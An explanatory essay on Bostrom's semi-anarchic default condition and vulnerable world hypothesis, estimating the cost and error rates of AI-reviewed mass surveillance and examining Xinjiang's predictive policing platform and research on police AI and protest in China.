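# The semi-anarchic default condition and whether advanced AI would end it

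## What the semi-anarchic default condition is

The term "semi-anarchic default condition" describes how the world is governed now. States punish most serious crime but cannot reliably prevent it, no authority stands above the states, and billions of people want very different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He argued that a world in this condition has survived its own inventions partly by luck, and that a future invention could devastate it. Artificial intelligence might be that invention or hasten it, but it might also give governments the policing and enforcement powers they now lack.

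Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball, which humanity has not yet drawn, would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His main illustration is an altered history of nuclear physics. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Suppose instead that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass were enough. He could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too. A ban on nuclear physics would have led every expelled student to guess at the reason. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are still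 destroyed, and the survivors live without electricity or glass, subject to police raids and watched by paid informants.

### The three features

Bostrom's definition has three parts:

1. *Limited capacity for preventive policing.* Preventive policing means detecting and stopping a forbidden act before someone carries it out. States lack surveillance and interception good enough to make illegal acts by individuals or small groups "virtually impossible", even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disfavours.
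2. *Limited capacity for global governance.* The world has no reliable way of solving coordination problems between states or of protecting what they share, least of all where vital national security interests are at stake.
3. *Diverse motivations.* Many people and many states act largely out of self-interest. A few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, and Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

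The policing standard is severe. A country that solved every murder and foiled nearly every terrorist plot would still fall short, because the standard requires making such acts virtually impossible to carry out. It is also narrow. It concerns acts that almost everyone abhors, so a state could meet it without being able to suppress tax evasion or dissent. The standard requires only the capacity to prevent these acts, so on Bostrom's account, a surveillance system that a government built in advance and kept on standby would already take the world out of this part of the condition.

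The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that the policing and governance features describe a civilization mostly by what it lacks. That description leaves open who would supply the missing powers, and by what right. Bostrom accepts that, as far as his hypothesis goes, a superpower dominant enough to impose a rescue scheme on everyone else would do as well as a legitimate world institution.

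### Anarchy between states and inside them

"Anarchy" already had a technical meaning in international relations. The theorist Kenneth Waltz took the absence of a global sovereign to be the ordering principle of world politics, and much scholarship since has tried to prove him wrong, as *After Anarchy?* (2025), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, recounts. Silviya Lechner's *Anarchy in International Relations* (2017) distinguishes three senses of the word: the lack of a common superior, disorder, and a relation between nominally equal sovereign states. Disorder is the sense that matters least to the discipline. Two countries can be at peace for a century and still live in anarchy, because there is no authority above them both.

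Bostrom's condition includes this kind of anarchy, but he treats it as a matter of degree. Waltz paired anarchy with a single alternative, hierarchy. Jack Donnelly (2023), in *Ordering Principles*, objects that Waltz's "hierarchy" is only a label for whatever is not anarchic, and that most international systems are both at once. Bostrom intends his concept to be fairly neutral between such schools of thought. A world with working arms inspections is less anarchic than one without them, and his argument depends on whether the difference is large enough.

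The larger difference is that he finds anarchy "at the bottom" too. Even capable states that try hard to prevent rape and murder don't prevent every case, so their control over individuals is imperfect. Societies can live with this because one murderer kills few people. If the same murderer had a weapon that could destroy a city, a failure rate that police now consider very low would be intolerable.

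### The hypothesis and its threshold

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, the world will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of the semi-anarchic default condition.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. At today's population, 15 per cent is more than 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of humanity, that is over twice the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and output mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold below human extinction because he wanted to know what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance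 or world government, and he thinks something well short of extinction would be.

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but adds that on present evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen approves of leaving the question open, since a question can be worth asking before anyone can answer it. He also warns against trusting the feeling that such a technology is absurd. William Leahy, who was chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War and had taught physics and chemistry, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said that he spoke "as an expert in explosives". His mistake shows that an informed person can miss a real danger, but it isn't evidence that another such danger exists.

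Nielsen proposes a rough converse, the Friendly World Hypothesis, that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if it stays semi-anarchic. Both hypotheses can be true. For example, a technology that killed a fifth of humanity and left the rest to rebuild would fit Bostrom's hypothesis without contradicting Nielsen's. Nielsen prefers to think of a range of positions between the two.

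The hypothesis also does not say that civilization is doomed, because it makes an exception for a civilization that sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom calls the world "stabilized" against a particular vulnerability when it has left that condition in a way that prevents the vulnerability from leading to catastrophe. How much has to change depends on the vulnerability.

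### Four types of vulnerability

A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The bomb made of glass and a battery is the standard example. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual and is beyond deterrence. He offers no data for that figure, but points to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000 people, who would not need to coordinate or even know of each other. The number who must succeed depends on the weapon. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities might survive. If the same work produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, Bostrom would expect civilization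 to end within a few years.

Type-2a vulnerabilities involve powerful actors, usually states, that can cause devastation and have incentives to do so. Bostrom's example is a nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker. During the Cold War, strategists believed missile submarines would survive any surprise attack and retaliate, which removed most of the reward for striking first. If submarines had been easy to track and launches hard to detect, each side would have had reason to attack out of fear that the other was about to. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligent AI in the same class. A leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and giving up the lead to someone willing to take more risk.

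In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each gain from a slightly damaging act, and the acts together devastate civilization, though no single actor can do much harm. For example, if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary driving and manufacturing could lead to 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of the forecast of about 3. Nobody would want that result, but people would still have as much incentive to drive as they do now.

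Type-0 is devastation by accident. Even well-coordinated actors would go ahead with a technology because they wrongly believed it was safe. For example, a physics experiment might set off a reaction that consumed the planet.

The types differ in who would cause the damage and why. Only someone with very unusual values would blow up a city knowing he would suffer greatly for it, so Type-1 becomes dangerous when enough people have the means. In Types 2a and 2b the motives are ordinary, such as fear of a rival or a wish to save money, and most people in the same position would do the same. A remedy aimed at rare fanatics can therefore be useless against Types 2a and 2b, where the problem is incentives.

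### Four ways to stabilize the world

Bostrom considers four responses: restrict technology, change motives, police preventively, and govern globally.

Restricting technology could in principle help with every type of vulnerability, since a weapon that is never invented can't do harm, but Bostrom rejects it as a general policy. He uses "technology" broadly enough to include scientific ideas and ways of organizing people, so a complete halt would mean stopping invention everywhere, and he considers permanent stagnation an existential catastrophe in itself. He prefers narrower limits. He would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because it could make bomb material easier to produce, and speed up protective work such as monitoring for disease outbreaks. Even if every possible invention will eventually be made, it helps if the protective ones come first. This gains time but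 does not solve cases where attack keeps a lasting advantage over defence.

Changing motives is most promising for Type-2a vulnerabilities, where a few more peaceable governments could make the difference. It is least promising for Type-1, where a single remaining attacker may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Type-2b, where almost everyone is tempted to do something that adds to the harm, falls in between.

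Preventive policing is the remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities. The threat of punishment does not deter people who accept their own ruin, so the state has to intercept them while they are still preparing. Bostrom describes a deliberately Orwellian way it might do so, with a camera around every neck and AI reviewing the footage. He thinks such policing is mostly unnecessary against Type-2b, because emissions build up slowly, governments can penalize polluters after the fact, and it does little harm if a few escape. It could backfire against Type-2a, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. He allows that better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but finds it equally plausible that the net effect would be to worsen conflict between states.

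Global governance deals with Type-2a directly. An institution that could bind every state would order all of them to dismantle their nuclear weapons, and would inspect as intrusively as necessary. It would also handle Type-2b by making states cut emissions when they would rather free-ride on the cuts of others. Its role in Type-1 is less obvious, but where one release of a pathogen can kill billions, a single country that declines to monitor its citizens endangers everybody, even if its reason is admirable, such as a constitutional right to privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

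This is why Bostrom regards policing and global governance as general solutions only when they are combined. A world with perfect policing but no global governance would still have states that attack each other or refuse to police. Effective global governance without the policing would not stop the man with the battery and the glass. Bostrom argues that with both, the world could withstand most vulnerabilities and keep inventing. Type-0 vulnerabilities would remain, because by definition their actors would make the same mistake even if they were coordinated. He also concedes in a note that either remedy might leave the world more exposed than before, for instance if rulers with great powers of surveillance made more foolish decisions. He presents all of this as one reason for strengthening such powers, and leaves open whether the objections outweigh it.

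### Five questions for any way out

The cases that follow range from thought experiments to treaties and working surveillance systems, and the same five questions apply to each.

1. Which of the three features does it change? A vaccine may save people from an attack and leave all three as they were.
2. Which vulnerability type does that address? Complete control over individuals does nothing to calm two governments on the edge of war.
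3. How reliable is it? If 8,000 people wanted to destroy a city, a system that stopped 99 in every 100 would let 80 through. The number of harmless people it flags on the way counts as well.
4. Does it reach every state? For the worst pathogens, one gap is enough.
5. Who could abuse it, and could it be undone? Bostrom uses the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" for a surveillance system that its builders mean to use sparingly and that a later ruler could turn to total control. He has the same worry about a world government: once a pernicious ideology had captured it, the regime might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

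## Watching everyone: costs and error rates in Bostrom's thought experiment

Bostrom calls his imagined system of total preventive policing the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate at any moment. He describes it in enough detail to estimate its cost and to test it against 8,000 attackers, the number implied by his guess of one attacker per million people. Paying for the system looks much easier than making it accurate enough, at least for weapons that have to succeed only once.

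### How the system would work

The vignette runs from a sensor on the body to a knock on the door:

1. *Sensor.* Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and with cameras that point in several directions. People may take it off only where other sensors cover them, which in the vignette includes most indoor spaces and motor vehicles.
2. *Upload.* The tag continuously sends encrypted video and sound to the cloud.
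3. *AI classification.* Algorithms interpret the feed in real time. They classify what the wearer is doing, how his hands move and what objects are nearby.
4. *Human review.* Suspicious feeds go to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex that operates around the clock. A "freedom officer" there watches the video and listens to the sound.
5. *Intervention.* The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag, and ask for an explanation or a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. Arrest is for the few who refuse to stop after repeated warnings.

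Encryption would not help a plotter much, because the cameras would record what he typed and what appeared on his screen. To protect privacy, software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until investigators need them, and AI and human overseers watch the officers. The system could catch attackers even if these safeguards, which Bostrom calls structured transparency, failed to keep a later ruler from using it for total control.

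Bostrom describes all this without endorsing it. He chose the names to remind readers of the full range of uses, and he says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he thinks people already know them well. He claims that a state making full use of 2019 technology could plausibly deal with a considerable part of the Type-1 range. Real surveillance systems, including China's, fall well short of what he describes.

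### The bill at $140 a head

Bostrom writes that if monitoring one person came to cost around $140 a year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

The population figure hardly affects the result. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which relays United Nations projections, gives 8.3 billion people for July 2026, and the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion. At 8.3 billion, the cost is $1.16 trillion a year. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output for 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The cost is about 0.9 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates and 0.5 per cent at purchasing-power parity.

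Bostrom's claim that $140 per person would come to less than 1 per cent of world GDP was weaker when he made it. The IMF puts world output in 2018 at $87.2 trillion at market rates and $132.7 trillion at purchasing-power parity. With roughly 7.7 billion people, the total was 1.2 per cent of the first figure and 0.8 per cent of the second, so the claim held only at purchasing-power parity. It now holds on both measures, partly because inflation has raised GDP in dollars while the $140 has not changed.

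Market exchange rates are the better measure for most of the cost, since cameras, chips and computing sell at world prices. Purchasing-power parity suits the officers' wages, which each country would pay at local rates. Both averages hide the burden on the poorest countries. Where output is $1,000 a head, $140 is 14 per cent of it, more than any government there could easily raise. Someone richer would have to pay, because a system that skipped the poorest countries would leave attackers places to work unwatched.

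Bostrom adds that at $140 the Panopticon would plausibly save money overall, even ignoring its use against catastrophes, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. He does not estimate those savings, which also depend on the system working as described.

### What it costs to have a model watch

Interpreting the footage is the expensive step. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote in March 2025 that having Google's Gemini model analyse streamed video appeared to cost roughly 10 cents per hour of footage. He also cites a calculation by the technologist Simon Willison that having Gemini analyse all 68,000 pictures in his photo library would cost $1.68. If each photo counts as one second of video, that is nearly 19 hours of footage at about 9 cents an hour, which is close to Stanley's figure.

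Those prices are a year and a half old, so they are only a starting point for 2026. The estimate below also assumes that:

- each person produces 16 hours of footage a day, or 5,840 hours a year, and nobody monitors sleep;
- the model analyses one camera view, although the freedom tag has several;
- sound costs nothing extra;
- the model goes through every hour once, at the price an ordinary customer pays;
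- the tags, data transmission, storage and staff are free.

At 10 cents an hour, interpretation costs $1.60 per person per day, or $584 a year, which is about four times Bostrom's figure. The table shows the total cost for 8.3 billion people at that price and at lower prices.

| Price per hour of footage | Per person per year | World total per year | Share of GDP, market rates | Share of GDP, purchasing-power parity |
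|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $584 | $4.8 trillion | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| 5 cents | $292 | $2.4 trillion | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| 2.4 cents | $140 | $1.16 trillion | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1 cent | $58 | $0.5 trillion | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The 2025 price would have to fall by about three quarters to meet Bostrom's target, and somewhat further to leave money for equipment. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, says his company's body cameras cost $70, according to 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here*. If this seller's figure is right and a camera lasts two years, the hardware uses $35 of the annual $140, leaving 1.8 cents an hour for interpretation.

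The assumptions could make the cost estimate too low or too high. Using four camera views instead of one would quadruple the cost. So would recording four frames a second instead of one, which might be necessary because one frame a second can miss a quick hand movement. On the other hand, a simple program in the tag could discard footage of people eating lunch or sitting on a bus. If it discarded nine tenths of the footage, the cost would fall to $58 per person even at the old price, but it might also discard the footage that shows a bomb.

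The system is affordable only if machines dismiss nearly everything without human review. If an officer spent five minutes a day on each wearer, that would take about 30 hours per wearer per year, and even at $5 an hour the wages would come to $152.

Traditional surveillance by people was never a feasible way to watch everyone. Bankston and Soltani's *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014) compared the costs of the methods that American police use to track a person's location. It put covert pursuit at $250 per hour per target on foot and $275 by car, according to The Dish's *Digital Stakeouts Are Dirt Cheap* (2014). Following one person on foot for 16 hours a day would cost $1.46 million a year. Following everyone would cost about 96 times world GDP, and even with one watcher per target, half of humanity would have to follow the other half. At 10 cents an hour, the model is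 2,500 times cheaper, but the comparison is loose because detectives have to find and keep up with someone who may be avoiding them, while the model processes footage from the target's own tag.

That expense used to protect people. Bankston and Soltani started from *United States v. Jones*, in which five Supreme Court justices wrote that 28 days of GPS tracking breached a reasonable expectation of privacy, and based their account of that expectation on cost. The National Interest's *The Shrinking Price of Mass Surveillance* reports their finding that with technologies such as GPS devices and drones, the cost per target approaches zero as the number of targets grows. The cost per target of interpretation by AI doesn't fall in quite the same way, because every additional hour of footage needs its own computation. That cost depends much more on the price of computing than on the number of people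 watched.

### False alarms

The false-positive rate of a detection system is the share of harmless people it wrongly flags. Suppose that over a year the Panopticon flags all 8,000 attackers in a world of 8 billion, and also flags one harmless person in every thousand, a rate of 0.1 per cent. It would then flag about 8 million harmless people. Although it misses no attackers, only about one flag in a thousand would be right, because harmless people outnumber attackers by about a million to one.

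A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per person per year would be hard to achieve, because the classifier would monitor each person for 5,840 hours a year. It could raise only one false alarm in about 5.8 million hours of footage. At one false alarm per million hours, it would flag some 47 million innocent people a year.

Bostrom suggests that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would likely give strong support to a policy that jailed a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that is 800,000 innocent prisoners, which requires a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, a tenth of the one above. He also mentions jailing anyone with a greater than 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city, as judged by unreliable indicators. If those probabilities were accurate, this policy would jail at most 99 innocent people per plotter, so the two are about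 equally harsh. He suggests gentler versions too. A state could bar weak suspects from buying the necessary equipment, or make only "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag. If the list of such individuals missed a tenth of the attackers, 800 of them would go untagged.

The vignette contains an obvious reply to the base-rate problem. A flag prompts an officer to look at a screen and perhaps ask the person what is in the box, so it need not lead to jail. Eight million flags at five minutes each take about 670,000 hours, a year's work for fewer than 400 full-time officers. Suppose this first check clears 99 of every 100 innocent people, and a visit by an inspector clears 99 of every 100 who remain. The number of innocent people under suspicion falls from 8 million to 80,000 after the first check and 800 after the second. If neither check clears an attacker, anyone still under suspicion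 is ten times more likely to be guilty than innocent.

So false alarms alone don't make the Panopticon unworkable. But the calculation assumes that the checks err independently, and they often wouldn't. If the software flags a chemistry teacher because of a hobby, the officer and the inspector may find the hobby suspicious too, and the same thing may happen again the next month.

It also assumes that someone checks the flags. Patrick McKenzie says in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, an episode of his podcast, that the US Treasury's financial-crimes office, FinCEN, receives roughly 4 million reports of suspicious transactions a year and reads almost none of them. That is about one report for every 85 Americans, more than ten times the flag rate assumed here. However, some people are the subject of several reports, and financial crime is far more common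 than apocalyptic terrorism. As McKenzie also argues, AI could now read such a backlog cheaply. But the model checking a flag may make the same mistakes as the model that raised it.

### Missed attackers

The miss rate, the share of real attackers whom the system fails to stop, is a serious problem for the Panopticon. In the worst case, a single release of a pathogen is enough to cause devastation. If each of the 8,000 attackers tries once, independently of the others, the chance that nobody succeeds is (1 − *m*) raised to the power 8,000, where *m* is the miss rate. For that chance to be 90 per cent, *m* has to be about 1.3 in 100,000.

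| Miss rate | Expected successes | Chance that nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 1.3 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

Ninety per cent is not especially safe either. If a new group of 8,000 made the attempt every year, the chance of getting through a decade would be about 35 per cent.

Some of the assumptions are too pessimistic. Most people who want to end civilization are probably not competent to do it. If only one in a hundred could carry out the attack, there would be 80 real attackers and the permissible miss rate would rise to 1.3 in 1,000. It also matters whether the system's failures are independent. If they were clustered, so that the system stopped everyone in most years and nobody in a rare bad year, the chance of a year without any successful attack would be higher for the same average miss rate.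 But attackers learn from each other, so the average miss rate would rise once one of them found a blind spot and published it.

The tolerable miss rate also depends heavily on the weapon. If each attacker could instead destroy one city and kill a million people, it would take 1,200 successful attacks to reach Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. A system that missed one attacker in ten would let 800 through, which is below that number. This would still be by far the worst event in history, and the economic damage would probably cross his separate GDP threshold well before the eight-hundredth city. Still, the tolerable miss rate is thousands of times higher for bombs than for the pathogen, so a mediocre Panopticon might be of some use against bombs but almost none against the pathogen.

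The follow-up checks that deal with false alarms make this problem worse, because each is another chance to let a guilty person go. If the software, the officer and the inspector each recognize 99 attackers in 100, and all three have to agree before anyone intervenes, they stop only 97 per cent of the 8,000 attackers and miss nearly 240. Because follow-up is cheap, operators can reduce the software's misses by setting it to flag far more people, but they can't do the same for the officer. An officer who believes one attacker's cover story in a hundred lets 80 attackers through, even if the software flags all 8,000.

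In a note, Bostrom sketches an alternative system that would send an anonymized feed to 100 random citizens and forward it to the authorities if at least ten thought it worth investigating. If each citizen has only a 30 per cent chance of recognizing an attack in preparation, the chance that fewer than ten recognize it is below the required one in 100,000. If each citizen wrongly suspects 5 per cent of innocent scenes, the panel still clears about 97 per cent of them. These figures assume that the citizens' votes are independent. In reality they would all be watching the same video, and if the decisive detail were off camera, they would all be wrong.

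### When interception is possible

Bostrom says interception depends on how long the weapon takes to prepare, how observable the preparation is, and whether anyone can tell it apart from behaviour the state doesn't want to prohibit. Better AI helps much more with some of these than with others.

A longer plot gives the police more chances to detect it. Suppose a plot takes a year and the system has a 20 per cent chance of noticing it each week. The chance that it goes unnoticed for all 52 weeks is about 0.9 in 100,000, which is within the limit for the pathogen. A detector that fails four times in five would therefore be good enough, provided that each week's chance is independent of the others. A weapon that takes an afternoon to prepare offers only one chance, so the detector has to be right 99.9987 per cent of the time. AI can't lengthen the preparation, because that depends on the weapon.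 It can shorten the response, since software can raise the alarm within seconds, but a drone that arrives in ten minutes is too late to stop a bomb that takes five minutes to prepare, and an officer speaking in the suspect's ear won't stop someone who is ready to die.

Observability is where AI has changed most. Cameras already record far more than people can watch, and unwatched footage can't help police prevent an attack. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) notes that AI systems can answer plain-language questions about video. He argues that AI makes mass spying possible in the way that computers and networks made mass surveillance possible. Plain-language questions are particularly valuable for preventive policing because there may be little time to prepare. Bostrom worries that the warning time for a new weapon might be hours or days,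 for example if a laboratory publishes a paper and a blogger in search of readers explains how anyone could use it to kill on a vast scale. Operators could then describe the danger in words without first collecting thousands of example videos.

But no model can interpret what the sensors fail to capture, and a tag under a thick coat captures very little. A missing signal is suspicious but also common. If each of 8 billion tags broke down once in ten years, more than 2 million would fail every day, and an attacker would only have to make their own tag's silence look like one of these failures.

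A more intelligent model can solve only part of the problem of telling an attack from innocent activity. It can combine a purchase in March with a conversation in June, and notice that together they make sense only as preparation for a weapon. In the case of the easy nuclear bomb, it might learn to recognize the particular arrangement of glass, metal and battery, which few people would build for any other reason. But it can't distinguish between two people whose observable behaviour is the same. A vaccine researcher and a murderer may grow the same virus with the same equipment, and differ only in what they intend to do on the last day. A state can reduce this problem by changing the rules, for instance by confining such work to licensed laboratories so that doing it in a garage becomes an offence that cameras can detect, but a murderer with a licence could still escape detection.

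### What detectors achieve now

Published evidence on detecting rare violent acts is thin and not encouraging. 404 Media describes the AI weapon detectors that many American schools have begun to install as notoriously inaccurate. The scanners have mistaken notebooks for weapons and missed actual weapons, and one administrator spoke of "the least safe day" because of the confusion they caused. The scanners' task should be easier than the Panopticon's, since they look for a known kind of object. However, 404 Media gives no error rates, and a purpose-built school scanner is a poor guide to what a general model could do in 2026. Schneier's observation concerns what such models can do, not how often they are wrong.

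Better studies could measure the false-alarm rate by running a classifier on millions of hours of ordinary life and counting the mistakes. The miss rate is much harder to measure because there are so few real attackers to test the system on. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1.3 attackers in 100,000, testers would need to see it stop about 230,000 in a row. They would have to stage nearly all of those attacks, using actors who lack the patience and ingenuity of someone who has spent years planning a real one. They also would not know what to stage for a weapon that nobody has invented yet.

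## AI surveillance and predictive policing in China

The existing system most like Bostrom's Panopticon is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang, north-west China. It pools data on the region's residents and flags people whose behaviour looks abnormal for officials to investigate, whether or not they have broken a law. Its builders meant it for preventive policing. In 2016 the state-owned military contractor CETC announced plans for a programme to predict terrorism from people's everyday behaviour. By 2017 the platform was helping officials decide whom to send to "political education" camps. Credible estimates put the number of people in those camps at up to a million, out of Xinjiang's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims.

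### What the platform collected and flagged

Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a November 2017 version of the phone app officials use to communicate with the platform, and had the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse engineer it. The researchers had no password and never saw the central system. They therefore have good evidence of the instructions officials received through the app on what to look for, but weaker evidence of how the central software selected people.

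The platform received images from street cameras, some with facial recognition, and the identifying codes of phones and computers from nearby sensors. "Data doors" at some checkpoints collected the same codes from people who thought they were only showing an ID card. Drivers had to swipe their ID cards to buy petrol. The platform also drew on records of electricity use and apparently of parcel deliveries. Officials collected much of the other data in person. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit households regularly, and the app had fields for everything from blood type to height in centimetres. The system appears to have covered everyone in the region, though it fell far short of having each person wear a camera.

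The platform flagged departures from normal life, most of which were legal under Chinese law. Someone could trigger an alert by using a phone or car registered to another person, leaving their home district without permission, staying abroad "too long", or letting their phone drop off the network. A relative's new phone number could also bring a person under suspicion. Officials had to check phones for 51 internet tools considered suspicious, including WhatsApp, and the authorities also counted "often avoiding using the front door" as suspicious.

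For example, when the platform detected unusual electricity consumption, it sent an official the dates and the meter reading. The official visited the household and chose a reason from a menu: new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with "no reasonable domestic use", or no explanation. The official then decided whether the police should investigate further. The response could be faster at checkpoints, where the app prompted officers to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or make an immediate arrest when the system matched a passer-by to its lists.

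Much of this needed very little AI. Human Rights Watch concluded that the platform seemed to run largely on conditional rules, such as "if the driver is not the registered owner, investigate". *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six surveillance and targeting systems, also describes the platform as using advanced computer vision to gather data and simple rules to decide whom to detain. The paper relies on earlier investigations, so it is weak evidence about how the platform chooses people in 2026.

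### From a flag to a camp

The best figures come from a police bulletin of 25 June 2017, one of the leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published as the China Cables. The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives the results for six days in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang:

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as suspicious | 24,412 | 100% |
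| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Placed under preventative surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Officials temporarily unable to act | 5,508 | 23% |

Those outcomes leave 419 people, fewer than 2 in 100, whom officials could have cleared. The Panopticon's follow-up checks had to clear nearly every innocent person, but officials in Xinjiang cleared almost nobody. The platform also flagged people at a higher rate. Even as a share of all 13 million Turkic Muslims in the region, it flagged 0.19 per cent in six days, almost double the 0.1 per cent a year in the Panopticon arithmetic.

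China dismissed the documents as "pure fabrication and fake news", according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. But a separate leak points to the same procedure. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The platform had apparently flagged them, and officials then evaluated them and sent them to camps.

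The officials had good reasons not to clear people, because they risked far more by releasing a future attacker than by interning a harmless person. According to official documents, those "who ought to be taken, should be taken", and the region's party secretary, Chen Quanguo, ordered surveillance with "no blind spots, no gaps". The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. The campaign also targeted officials deemed disloyal, which made leniency dangerous, especially for officials from ethnic minorities.

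One woman told Human Rights Watch that police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He explained that new phones in the country where he lived came with it installed, and when the police asked for a receipt, she sent one. Shortly afterwards, the authorities took him to a camp. He had offered an innocent explanation and evidence for it, which is what the freedom officer in Bostrom's vignette is supposed to ask for.

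### Whether it prevented violence

The Chinese government says it needs such systems to counter separatism, terrorism and extremism. Xinjiang had suffered real attacks, notably the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital. In a March 2019 white paper, the government claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. It describes the camps as vocational training that steers Muslims away from extremism. *Arrest by Algorithm*, from the conservative American outlet The Daily Wire, quotes a Chinese reply to the leaks that calls Xinjiang "much safer" and says tourism rose by 40 per cent in a year and local GDP by more than 6 per cent.

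These figures can't establish that violence fell, though it may well have, or that the platform was responsible for any decline. Tourism and GDP don't measure attacks. Arrest numbers depend on what counts as terrorism or extremism, and Chinese law defines both so broadly that authorities can punish people for an "abnormal" beard. Human Rights Watch also says the government's control of information makes accurate accounts of violence in Xinjiang extremely difficult to obtain.

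Even a reliably documented fall in attacks would be hard to attribute to prediction, because the government introduced the platform alongside street-corner police stations, checkpoints, tighter borders and mass internment. Locking up a million people, about one in 13 of the Turkic Muslim population, would probably prevent some violence even if officials chose them at random. To show that the platform's flags prevented more, researchers would have to compare the people it flagged with similar people it didn't, and nobody has published such a comparison.

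The government's own numbers also count against its claim to target terrorists "with precision". In one week, officials in part of Xinjiang sent more people to camps than police in the whole region say they arrested for terrorism in about five years. Human Rights Watch argues that gathering information against genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the system. That is a reasonable inference from the app, which did tell officials to look for violent recordings and the families of suicide bombers, but most of what it singled out had no clear connection with terrorism. However, an app for local officials might not show what the security services knew from other sources.

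### Police AI and protest

The evidence on dissent is much better and covers most of China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether places had less unrest after their local police bought facial-recognition AI. They took 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, and found about 28,000 public security contracts.

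Police buy AI where they expect unrest. A rise of one standard deviation in a prefecture's unrest was associated with a rise of 0.2 standard deviations in police AI purchases in the next quarter. Places with a lot of police AI might therefore have more protest than others even if the technology reduced protest, so a simple comparison between them would be misleading.

The economists got round this by using the weather. When protest breaks out somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether it breaks out in a given prefecture too, and no police force can arrange a thunderstorm. An algorithm chose the combinations of weather and unrest elsewhere that best predicted local unrest. The economists then estimated, in simplified form:

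Unrest = *a* × (police AI) + *b* × (weather) + *c* × (weather × police AI) + controls

Here "weather" means conditions that favour protest, and "police AI" means all the AI the local police had bought up to the previous quarter. With all variables in standard deviations, *b* is about 0.92 and *c* about −0.23. In a prefecture with average police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to protest than average raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. One standard deviation more police AI cuts that effect by 25%, to 0.69. The reduction was at least half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, but cameras without the AI had no such effect.

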